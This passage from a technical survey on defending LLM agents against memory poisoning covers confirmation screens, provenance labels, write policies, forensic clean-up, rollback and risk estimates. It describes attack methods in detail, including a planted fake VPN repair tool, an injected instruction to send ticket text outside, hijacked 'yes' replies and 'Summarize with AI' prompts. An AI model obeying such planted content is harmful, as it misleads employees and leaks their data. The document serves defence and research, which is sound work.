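### Asking the user before saving

A system can show the user each proposed memory and save it only if the user agrees. This catches memories that are clearly false or strange, such as a preference the user never expressed. But each request interrupts the user, and someone who sees dozens of sensible memories a day is likely to stop reading them.

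An attacker can also exploit the user's agreement. One MPBench attack plants an instruction that takes effect when the user next gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". The user means to continue the task, but the agent treats the reply as permission to save a memory entry. Confirmation therefore needs its own button or screen, outside the conversation, with the exact text of the proposed entry.

Even a careful user may not know whether a memory entry is true. An employee with a broken VPN connection, for example, has no particular reason to know which repair tool the manufacturer recommends. Following the link to the source won't help if the site shows people a different page from the one it showed the agent, so the confirmation screen should show the passage the agent received. Questions about VPN procedures should go to someone who maintains the VPN.

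### Recording where an entry came from

Provenance lets the system treat a note from a web page differently from one that an employee typed. Components commonly sign what they write with a cryptographic key. But *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature shows only that an authorised component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true. If the support agent summarises the attacker's page, it puts a valid signature on the summary.

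*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which earlier entries each memory entry derives from, with a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly each one influenced it. A second language model can estimate the weights, or the system can compute them from the model's attention. If every link in the chain from an outside source to an entry has a weight above a threshold, the entry inherits the label "untrusted". The agent can still read the entry, but the system blocks sensitive actions based on it.

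The threshold is difficult to set because influence becomes harder to detect with each rewrite. Ouyang and Hou model a case in which the estimated weight of the K-th link is

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The first five links then have weights of 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the system would keep the untrusted label through four rewrites of the false VPN note and lose it at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system which allows five rewrites needs a threshold of 0.10 or less. With a lower threshold, the system will also label more notes that the web page barely influenced.

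In a simulation with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one kind, and adding derivation records stopped all three. The bookkeeping took less than a millisecond per operation. The simulation fixed the attacker's behaviour in advance and called no real language model. It therefore confirms that the rules work as designed, but does not show how accurate the weights would be in practice.

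Dash and colleagues recommend using provenance at retrieval too, by demoting or quarantining entries from untrusted sources. They also want the summariser to distinguish trusted from untrusted text when it compacts a session. Otherwise, a summary can mix an employee's words with a web page's, and no single provenance label will be accurate.

### A write policy applied to three VPN notes

A write policy combines provenance with a judgement of what kind of entry the agent wants to save. Torres and colleagues built three such policies, of increasing strictness, into a defence called AM-Sentry. In the middle one, a language model scores each proposed entry from 0 to 1 on four fields:

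- origin *o*: 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for an internal message, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender and 0 if unknown
- trust *r*: how reliable the information seems
- type *t*: 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact
- utility *u*: how useful the entry would be in later tasks

Ordinary code then computes two numbers:

usefulness U = 0.6u + 0.4r

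vulnerability V = t × (1 − o)

The policy saves an entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. Torres and colleagues wrote it for email and calendar invites, but it applies easily to the support agent. Suppose the agent is about to save three notes after closing the VPN ticket. The first, from the manufacturer's release notes, is that version 5.2 of the VPN client drops connections and version 5.3 fixes this. The second, from the attacker's page, is an instruction to send the text of each VPN ticket to an outside address. The third, also from the attacker's page, states that a repair tool is the manufacturer's official fix. The scores below treat the manufacturer like a client and assume that all three notes look useful.

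| Note | o | r | t | u | U | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5.3 fixes the fault | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | Saved |
| Send ticket text to an outside address | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Rejected |
| The fake tool is the official fix | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | Saved |

The false claim passes despite the lowest possible trust score. A fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is 0 whatever its origin, and high utility alone meets the usefulness threshold. Even repair steps from an untrusted page would pass, because a workflow scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

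The test results are consistent with this weakness. The middle policy admitted at least 70% of the polite attacks when GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring. The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that an attack has manipulated the first. It reduced admissions to an average of 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but admitted 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

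Only the checklist's item on potential harm could stop the fake repair tool, because a score below 0.6 on that item leads to automatic rejection. Suppose the model misses the harm and gives the note 0 for its source and for verifiability, and 1 on every other item. The critical items then average 0.5 and the others 0.75, so the final score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the note passes because the pass mark is 0.4.

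The defence made the agents slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues gave the agents 32 emails and calendar invites from a simulated working week, then tested their recall and use of tools. With the memory system A-Mem, the overlap between the agents' answers and the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 in the affected configurations. ExpeL, which stores past plans of action, generally lost more performance as the policy became stricter. Torres and colleagues didn't test web pages or attackers who knew about the defence, and they chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

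#### Storing a claim without believing it

An agent can also save the false claim with a lower status. SAGE-Mem, the system in *Before It Persists*, stores observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only when they have enough support from independent sources and don't conflict with anything. The claim about the repair tool would remain evidence until another source confirmed it.

It is hard to know whether sources are independent, since an attacker can publish the same claim on several domains. *ZoneClaw* (2026) notes that four existing defences judge single writes or actions and don't check whether content outside the attacker's control supports the claim. The support agent could sensibly promote a repair tool only if the manufacturer's own site or the company's IT staff name it. The drawback for the user is that the agent would learn more slowly, especially about rare faults,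 where a correct note from a forum may have no second source for weeks.

### Checking memories against each other

*A-MemGuard* (2025) compares related memories when the agent retrieves them. The system works out what action each memory would lead the agent to take and looks for one that differs from the rest. If four notes about VPN faults lead to updating the client and one leads to downloading a repair tool, the download stands out. The system then stores the mistake as a "lesson" in a separate memory, which the agent can consult later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%.

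The comparison assumes that several memories bear on the question and that most of them are sound. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that tested an adaptation of A-MemGuard, had to skip the check when there was only one memory, because there was nothing to compare it with. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent ones, because the poisoned entries become the consensus. An agent can also flood its own store by saving a new note each time it recommends the fake tool.

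Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit memories of plain facts, such as a contact's email address, because they contain no reasoning to compare. In their own retrieval screen, a model checks the relevance and source of each retrieved entry and looks for embedded instructions and contradictions. Combined with the strictest write policy, this screen lowered the average rate of completed attacks from about 60% without a defence to below 12% with three of the models and 20% with Llama.

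#### What checks cost when nobody is attacking

Any check on retrieved memories runs on every question, even though attacks are rare. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks, repeating each test three times. One defence asked a model to trust or drop each retrieved memory without showing it the question or the original conversation. The model dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found only two whose content gave a reason to drop them.

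Answers were about as accurate as before (+0.6 percentage points, with a margin of roughly three points either way). Each question had up to ten retrieved memories, so losing one seldom mattered. Losing one could matter more to a support agent that has a single good note on an obscure fault. This defence used 3% more tokens, and all four together used 4.5% more.

Bhowmik also tested a provenance check and found no downside. But the conversations came entirely from users, so the check had no outside content to block. The result is weak evidence about agents that read the web.

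### Keeping a separate safety record

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an agent a second memory that holds only information relevant to safety. Before each action, one component updates this record with the latest events, and another uses it to approve or block the action. If an agent reads a suspicious page early in a task and tries to send a file twenty steps later, the record still contains the warning about the page. Because the record is short, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, whereas rereading the full history at every step would make it grow with the square of that number.

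The ShadowMem system reduced the success rate of an injection attack spread over many steps to zero. The agent still completed 73% of harmless tasks, about the same as without the defence. In a different test, malicious users chained tool calls that each looked innocent. ShadowMem cut their success rate from 100% to 8.3%, but used about 7,000 extra tokens per task.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from their study. The safety record covers one session, starting with the user's first instruction, and a poisoned note may have entered memory weeks earlier. The judging component might still block an attempt to send ticket text to an unknown address, but it would have no record of the web page that prompted the attempt. An operator could keep the safety record between sessions, but it would then be another persistent memory that needs protection, since the agent's behaviour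 can influence what goes into it.

### Requiring fresh authority for consequential actions

Operators can also accept that some poisoned content will get through, and limit what a memory can authorise. A stored note may then inform the agent's answer, but it can't by itself justify a payment, a message to an outside address or a change to security settings. For those actions, the agent needs permission from the current user or from a policy the operator wrote.

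*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this rule. The main model does not receive the text of untrusted memories by default. A second model, which has no tools, searches them and returns placeholders. Before the main model can read the text behind a placeholder or pass it to a sensitive tool, a confirmation screen shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another model then decides whether to allow it.

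Jiang and colleagues proved that under PerMIT, a value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or someone approved that exact value for that tool. They checked the core of the proof by computer. None of the email attacks from Das and colleagues' benchmark succeeded against PerMIT, even when lightweight models made the decisions.

The guarantee depends on every approval being right. An approval also stays in force for a value and a tool, whatever the purpose or date, so an outside address that someone approves for one email can receive a later email about something else. For a payment or a password, an operator would do better to require approval every time.

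The main drawback for users is having to answer constant confirmation requests. PerMIT can share this work among users by combining their approvals until an entry needs no further confirmation. In a test with up to 90 agents building a shared store, none of the direct injections the researchers tried reached that status. A plausible falsehood is harder to stop. If several employees approve the fake repair tool because it sounds right, their approvals would make it easier for everyone else to use.

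Blocking actions can also interfere with legitimate work. In *ZoneClaw*'s tests, a defence called ClawGuard stopped every attack in a scenario involving blind copies of emails. However, the agent completed its assigned work in only 9 of 15 trials when a user started the task, and 11 of 15 when the task ran on a schedule.

An agent can cause harm without taking any action that a system would block. When the support agent tells an employee to install the fake repair tool, it only answers a question, and the employee installs the tool. An operator can reduce this risk by treating download links, contact details and payment information in answers as consequential and checking them against an approved list.

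### Whether the separation of commands and data survives storage

Several designs try to prevent prompt injection by keeping the user's commands separate from the data an agent reads. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model plans the task from the user's request without seeing untrusted content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, with software that checks each tool call against rules about where the data came from. For example, the rules can allow text from a web page into a summary but prevent it from supplying the address for an email.

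This separation can make an agent much less useful. Jiang and colleagues cite a result in which CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works. A plan made before the agent has read anything suits such tasks poorly. Fixing a VPN fault is often similar, because the next step depends on what the agent found on the last page.

CaMeL's labels protect data while the program runs. If the agent saves web text to a memory that stores only words, the label is lost, and the next session loads the text as the agent's own knowledge. Ouyang and Hou argue that FIDES, a related design, similarly enforces labels while the agent plans but loses them when a model rewrites labelled content as a new memory. The protection therefore lasts only if the memory system also stores the labels and applies them to whatever the agent derives from the text.

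Newer systems keep track of untrusted data between sessions. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for agents, stores trust labels in each file's metadata, so a command that opens the file weeks later inherits them. Flowsh trusts the user's other programs, which can change the labels. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), saves its record of untrusted data at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next. PerMIT keeps untrusted memories behind its confirmation screen for as long as they exist.

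A system that stores labels must also decide how far they spread. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that treating everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted would be safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work. *AgentKernel* labels individual entries and accepts the risk that an attacker may write text that obscures an entry's source. As a backstop, it limits what each tool can do, regardless of the memory's label.

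Labels can also go out of date. Most current defences check an entry only when the agent writes it, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding*. If an attacker takes over an approved technology blog in March and the operator finds out in May, every note the agent saved from it in between still carries a trusted label, and so do the notes derived from those.

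## Finding and removing poisoned entries

Suppose an employee reports that the support agent recommended a VPN repair tool that the manufacturer doesn't make. The operator could search the memory for the tool's name and delete the note that mentions it. This would destroy evidence, and other notes might repeat the claim in different words. A safer investigation follows these steps:

1. **Preserve the store.** Stop the agent from writing to memory, then copy the whole store, including its indexes, logs and backups.
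2. **Find the entries behind the answer.** The agent's log should list every entry that was in the model's context. Without such a log, the investigator has to repeat the search on the copy, which may return different entries if the memory has changed.
3. **Find the source.** Trace each suspect entry to the session that wrote it and the page the agent read in that session.
4. **Find the descendants.** Look for every summary, note, cached answer and file that came from the suspect entries.
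5. **Remove or restore.** Delete the affected entries or go back to an earlier copy of the memory.
6. **Block the source.** Do this in the agent's browsing tool and in the indexing program, or the next refresh could store the page again.
7. **Test again.** Ask the original question and reworded versions of it in new sessions.

These steps repair only the memory. An employee who installed the tool still has it, so the operator also needs the log to find everyone who received the advice.

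### Evidence to keep from each fetch

A clean live page does not prove that the site served the agent clean content, because the site may be cloaking the page or may have edited it since the agent's visit. The only record of what the agent received is the one the operator kept.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The bytes the site returned, before text extraction | The exact wording, and whether a browser would have hidden it |
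| The full address, including redirects | Which site supplied the text |
| The request's identity: declared name, headers, network address and software | Which kind of visitor received this version |
| The time of the request | Which session read the page, and which entries could have come from it |
| A hash of the bytes | Whether anyone has altered the saved copy since |

A memory entry is a poor substitute for a saved copy of the page, because the memory writer has usually reworded the text. A thousand saved pages of 300 kilobytes each take up only 300 megabytes. They may contain customer data, so the operator should restrict access to them.

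The hash is useful only if the operator computes it at the time of the fetch and stores it where the agent cannot change it. Even then, it does not prove to an outsider that the site sent those bytes. A recording of the encrypted connection does not prove this either, because both ends hold the same keys and either could have produced the recording.

An investigator who has a record of the original request's identity can fetch the page again as the agent and as a browser, using the comparison procedure for cloaking. If only the agent's copy names the repair tool, the site is still cloaking. If both copies are clean, the attacker may have stopped, and the saved bytes remain the best evidence.

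### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

When a log shows that ten passages were in the context, an investigator still has to work out which of them caused the answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called RAGForensics. Given a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, the tool retrieves the five closest passages and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards that answer. It removes the passages that do and searches again, until the model flags none of the five.

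The researchers tested the tool on three attacks and three datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. A simpler method, asking the model which passages it had used, missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's passages. The researchers also tried attacks designed to evade the tool, such as adding the correct answer to the poisoned text, but it still missed at most 4.7%.

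RAGForensics tells the model to ignore whether a passage is true. If an employee reports a correct answer as wrong, the tool could therefore flag the manufacturer's own manual, so someone should confirm the error before running it. If the same wrong answer comes back after the tool has removed the flagged passages, Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model itself caused the error. The tool doesn't work on attacks that aim to cause random errors, and the researchers did not test it on agents' memories or actions.

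An earlier method looks for signs of poisoning inside the model. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal activations of models as they were about to answer, then trained a small network on these activations to distinguish poisoned answers from correct ones. The network caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones.

RevPRAG could provide the first sign that an answer is poisoned, but it does not identify the passage responsible. It also needs access to the model's activations, and it was tested on open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers are poisoned, the detector would flag about 100 correct answers along with those 10.

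### Finding the descendants

Once an investigator has a suspect entry, they can compare copies of the memory from before and after the session that wrote it to see what else that session wrote, as Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues did in *MemoryDojo*. Entries that later sessions derived from it are harder to find. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with an agent that learned new skills from old ones. Removing only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. When the skills learned from them were also removed, the agent recovered more of it, but not all.

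Most memory products do not follow these links. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) invalidated a source in six memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the items built from it remained available to the agent.

A system can trace a poisoned entry's descendants only if it recorded each entry's parents when it wrote the entry. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) compare two rules for deciding which items count as parents. The strict rule counts everything in the model's context. The looser rule counts only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new entry's, so it can miss an item that supplied a single detail.

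*MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that uses such records for repairs. When someone retracts an entry, the system revokes beliefs based on it and quarantines affected summaries until it can rebuild them. It logs which tool actions someone should reverse and which are irreversible, but does not undo any itself. It never repairs a descendant whose parents it did not record. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), rollback in general can only be as complete as the investigator's list of descendants. It therefore makes sense to search the memory for the false claim as well, by exact words and by meaning.

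### One poisoned note, a summary and two later notes

Suppose the support agent's memory developed as follows:

- **3 March.** The agent reads the attacker's page and saves note A, which names the repair tool as the official fix.
- **6 March.** A program writes a weekly summary from note A and nine genuine notes.
- **10 March.** The agent reads the summary, recommends the tool to another employee and saves note B, which says that the tool worked.
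- **12 March.** The agent reads note B and saves note C, which recommends trying the tool first. Note C also records a correct server address that an employee supplied.
- **16 March.** An employee reports the tool.

By then the agent has also saved 60 genuine notes. It wrote five of them in sessions where the summary was in the context, though none mentions the tool. The operator has a snapshot from 2 March.

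| Action | Poison left in memory | Genuine memory lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete note A | The summary and notes B and C | None |
| Delete note A and all recorded descendants, under the strict rule | None, if the records are complete | The rest of the summary, the server address and five notes |
| Restore the snapshot of 2 March | None, if the poisoning began on 3 March | All 60 notes and the server address |

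Deleting only note A achieves very little, because notes B and C look like experience from the agent's own work. Deleting by provenance removes all the poisoned entries, but also some harmless material. After withdrawing all nine affected entries at once, the operator can recover most of that material by rebuilding the summary from its nine genuine notes, copying the server address from the employee's original message, and restoring the other five notes after someone has read them.

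If the system failed to record that note C came from note B, deleting by provenance would leave C in place. Restoring the snapshot doesn't require those records, but the snapshot must predate the poisoning. If the agent had already visited the attacker's site in February, the snapshot could contain an older copy of the claim.

### What deletion by provenance costs

The strict rule for recording parents can make deletion very broad. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane estimate that if a random fraction p of the original messages has to go, an entry built from f messages survives with probability

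(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, an entry built from 4 messages has a 4% chance of being removed, while one built from 100 has a 63% chance. Measured losses agree well with this. When a model summarised whole sessions and could read earlier summaries, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the derived entries. When it extracted facts from four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8%. An operator who wants repairs to remove fewer entries should therefore have the memory writer work from small pieces of text.

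Rebuilding cannot always restore what was removed. Zhao and colleagues withdrew all affected items before repairing any, then returned only those that passed a check. After a source was deleted, their method restored 22.4% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other, where many items could not exist without the deleted source.

#### Deleting by source

A cruder method removes every entry that came directly from an untrusted source, but doesn't trace entries later derived from it. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries. This method scored best, at 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and erasing everything both score 0. Detectors of suspicious content scored 0.036, because most of the poison was plausible falsehoods.

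No automatic procedure could remove poison mixed into a trusted entry, as in note C, without destroying the genuine entry. Munirathinam's tool sends such entries to a person. The benchmark is small and Munirathinam built it, so the exact scores matter less than the failure to remove this kind of poison automatically.

#### Letting a model do the repair

An operator might also ask the agent to clean its own memory. In MemSecBench, Chen, Xie and colleagues gave poisoned agents a general cleanup request that did not identify the poison. The agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, but they also kept all the genuine memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. Results ranged from 21% to 93% across configurations. The lowest and highest results both came from configurations using A-MEM, so the memory system alone does not determine how well the cleanup works.

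In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of repairing 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. They identified the faulty memories for each method, so the test did not cover finding them. After each repair, they checked whether the agent now gave the right answer and whether it failed again when they repeated the question with the repaired memory.

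| Repair | Right answer (%) | Failed again (% of corrected cases) | Harmless memories kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 0 |
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0 | 43.1 | 78.9 |
| Let a model choose what to repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 100 |
| Trace dependents and redo the affected steps | 85.3 | 26.6 | 100 |

Tracing gave the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of them failed on the second attempt. Redoing about three quarters of all steps, instead of about an eighth, cut that share to 7.1% but raised the average number of model calls from 5.7 to 24.

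The test provides little evidence about removing descendants. The tracing method keeps a derived memory if it also has support from a source that nobody has identified as faulty, and 141 of 143 derived memories met this condition. In the VPN example, the method might keep note C because the employee's genuine server address also supports it.

### Snapshots and rollback

Restoring a snapshot is simplest when the operator discovers the poisoning quickly. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write, so an operator could restore the memory to its state just before note A and lose only what the agent learned afterwards. It cannot undo effects outside the memory, such as an email the agent has sent.

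Common developer tools offer narrower kinds of rollback, according to Su and colleagues. Google's Vertex AI can restore an earlier version of a single memory, but doing so would not repair a summary based on that memory. Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, and OpenAI's Agents SDK can remove recent items from a session's history, but neither restores long-term memory as a whole.

Restoring a snapshot can also bring back material that the operator removed for good reason. If an employee had a private phone number deleted on 9 March, the snapshot of 2 March still contains it. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to reflect every deletion and change in access rights made since the snapshot.

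Copies of a deleted entry may remain elsewhere. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table. Their system, LinEra, encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of whatever it was derived from, so destroying a source's key makes everything recorded as derived from it unreadable, even in backups. In their tests, someone with all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion and none after deletion with LinEra. Investigators would have to save a readable copy of a poisoned entry as evidence before destroying its key.

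### Testing the repaired memory

Deleting a poisoned entry usually corrects the answers it affected, but an operator must first find it. In *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents* (2026), Gao and colleagues already knew which entry was poisoned. When they deleted it and repeated the search, more than 90% of the affected answers became clean.

To check whether a planted claim is gone, a tester should ask questions that would bring it up, in new sessions and in different words, and also search the stored text directly, including summaries, files and backups. An entry that one search misses may still appear in another. Checking only the deleted record is not enough. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) shows that a model could recover a record's information from an item derived from it, even after the system had confirmed that the record was gone.

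The questions should continue for several weeks, because an overlooked entry derived from a poisoned one can produce new notes. Little is known about how such repairs go in practice. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found no figures on how quickly organisations need to recover and no long-term case study of a system in real use.

### What users of commercial assistants can delete

Someone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini cannot copy the memory store or inspect its provenance records, and depends on the controls the company provides. Little evidence shows whether those controls display and delete every derived memory. The repair experiments ran on systems whose stores the researchers could read, and *Always-On Agents* describes verifying deletion in such memories as largely unsolved.

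An assistant's statement that it has forgotten something is weak evidence that it has, since Gemini's reports of what it had saved did not always match what Pulipaka and colleagues could find.

A user who suspects poisoning can save a copy of the suspicious memory, delete it, and then delete the conversation or file it came from, if the product allows this. Asking about the same subject in a new conversation may reveal a surviving copy, though an answer without the false claim does not rule one out. If the claim returns, the user can clear the whole memory or switch it off, but will lose everything useful in it.

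## Estimating the risk for a particular agent

An operator can combine four numbers to estimate how likely poisoning is to affect a particular agent. Exposure is the chance that the agent reads a hostile page in a given period, such as a month. The write, retrieval and use rates are the chances that the poison then gets through each later step:

risk = exposure × write rate × retrieval rate × use rate

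The last three are conditional rates, because each covers only the cases that got through the previous step. A use rate of 69% means a model acts on 69% of the false memories already in its context. The share of users who get a bad answer would be lower, since many agents never read the hostile page and some that read it save nothing.

The product is the chance that a hostile page affects the answer to one later question. Multiplying it by the number of later questions gives the expected number of affected answers. The chance of at least one affected answer is harder to calculate because successful attacks cluster in certain runs, as they did in *MemoryDojo*.

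### Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a worked example

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the write, retrieval and use rates separately and, in an appendix, followed individual false memories through all three steps. The table compares the two methods for tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the memory tool and the later session was on a related subject.

| | Written (%) | Retrieved (%) | Used (%) | All three steps (%) |
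|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour goals, measured separately | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 40 |
| Behaviour goals, followed through | 72 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 52 |
| Action goals, measured separately | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 4 |
| Action goals, followed through | 3 | 100 | 100 | 3 |

For behaviour goals, such as planting a false preference, multiplying the separate rates gives 0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69, or about 40%, but following the memories through gave 52%. Part of the gap arises because the 64.2% write rate covers 500 goals, while the appendix uses 100 of them, and Sonnet saved a larger share of those. With a write rate of 72%, the product would be 45%.

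The other seven points arise because the steps are not independent. The separate use rate covers all 100 false memories, including 28 that Sonnet had not saved. When every memory was in the context, Sonnet used 53 of the 72 it had saved (74%). If the main table comes from the same runs, it used only 16 of the other 28 (57%). The plausibility that gets a false memory saved may also make an agent more likely to act on it. If so, multiplying average rates gives too low a figure.

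Multiplying the highest success rates for each step can also overstate the risk, because a single text may not achieve all of those rates. In Zang and colleagues' tests, wording that made poison easier to retrieve also made it harder to get into the agent's memory.

For action goals, such as changing where an agent uploads files, multiplying the separate rates gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%. In the appendix, Sonnet saved 3 of 100 false memories, and all three were retrieved and used. Three cases are too few to establish a use rate, since a true rate of 30% could produce the same result. Both methods still give an overall rate of a few per cent.

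Sonnet's low figure for action goals is due almost entirely to the write step. If a poisoned note arrives another way, such as in a file an employee imports, the operator should start from the product of the retrieval and use rates, which is 56%.

A high write rate is also a poor guide to which model is most at risk. In the appendix, GPT-5.5 saved all 100 of the false behaviour memories but completed the attack in 58% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 92 and completed it in 74%.

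#### Adjusting the figures to the agent's work

These percentages apply to later questions on a related subject. When the questions were on unrelated subjects and a language model chose which memories to retrieve, no model with end-to-end results completed more than 1% of the behaviour attacks or 5% of the action attacks. If one in ten of a user's later questions is related to the false memory, Sonnet's average for behaviour goals falls from 52% to about 5% per question.

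The estimate also depends on the definition of "used". Pulipaka and colleagues counted any influence on an answer. The false memory had some influence on Sonnet's answers in 71 of 200 behaviour conversations, but materially shaped them in only 45. If the same proportion holds for related questions, counting only material influence lowers the 52% to about 33%.

For action goals, the use rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents acted on the false memory in 90% of server administration tasks, 43% of customer support tasks and 9% of social media tasks, averaged over six models and both related and unrelated tasks. The server figure comes from only 30 runs, but the range is wide enough that an operator should test the agent on its own tasks.

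### What researchers have found outside the laboratory

All of these calculations assume that the model has already received the hostile text. Estimating exposure requires evidence of what people actually publish.

#### Links with pre-filled prompts

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies among AI-related links in email traffic. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools that generate the buttons make the practice easy to copy.

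This is clear evidence of real attempts to change assistants' memories, but it provides little evidence about exposure through web browsing. The text arrives as if the user had typed it, so the assistant doesn't have to read a hostile page, and a rule against saving web content may not stop the attempt.

Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked the buttons or how many memories changed. The effects varied between assistants, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The harms Microsoft describes, such as a finance chief committing millions to a vendor because of a planted recommendation, are hypothetical.

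#### Visible instructions and hidden text

Some sites address AI systems openly. Besides the instructions in llms.txt files, Chen and colleagues found three sites that steer the model in a Markdown version that anyone can request. Two are documentation sites that tell agents the page overrides what they remember from training. The third is a company's site that tells agents how to describe the company and which categories not to put it in.

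Hidden instructions are more common than visible ones, although both are rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches by hand and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million, from 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, about 87% of which were invisible to people.

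About half of these injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. Those injections would never reach the memory of an agent that receives only the page's extracted text.

Most of the injections also had little to do with the attacks in this section. The largest group, 8,894 injections, tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 tried to protect personal data or copyright. Only 1,521 promoted a product, source or person, or demanded good reviews, and 13 tried to extract secrets. An injection could belong to more than one group. Khodayari and colleagues did not separately count attempts to write to memory.

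The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting the page in four ways. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that would show the model that a passage was hidden, so an operator's choice of text extractor can affect this rate. The test had models summarise a page rather than save memories, so its results cannot replace a measured write rate.

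In April 2026, Google described how it had searched Common Crawl using known phrases, classification by Gemini and human review. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most were simple, and the attempts at data theft seemed especially crude. Google did not say how common these were overall, but reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

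These searches find only instructions, so they miss a page that names a fake VPN repair tool as the official fix. Counts of injections therefore don't measure how often agents encounter false claims that someone published to mislead them.

#### From a web-wide rate to an agent's exposure

Suppose a support agent reads 10,000 pages a month, and hostile text is as common on them as in Common Crawl, at 8 pages per million. The agent would encounter an injection about once a year. About 11% of the affected pages in the combined data contained promotional injections, so it would encounter one of those roughly once a decade.

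This calculation underestimates the risk if an attacker writes a page for the questions the agent gets. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 concerns an obscure VPN error code, and the attacker's page is the first search result for that code. An agent that handles 2,000 tickets a month would read the page about twice a month. The page would account for most of this agent's exposure while barely changing the web-wide rate.

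GitHub, where programmers share code, has real examples of such targeting. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, code contributions and comments for text that the site doesn't display but an agent receives. They found 2,281 cases of such text addressed to AI systems. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one per 3.3 million items searched.

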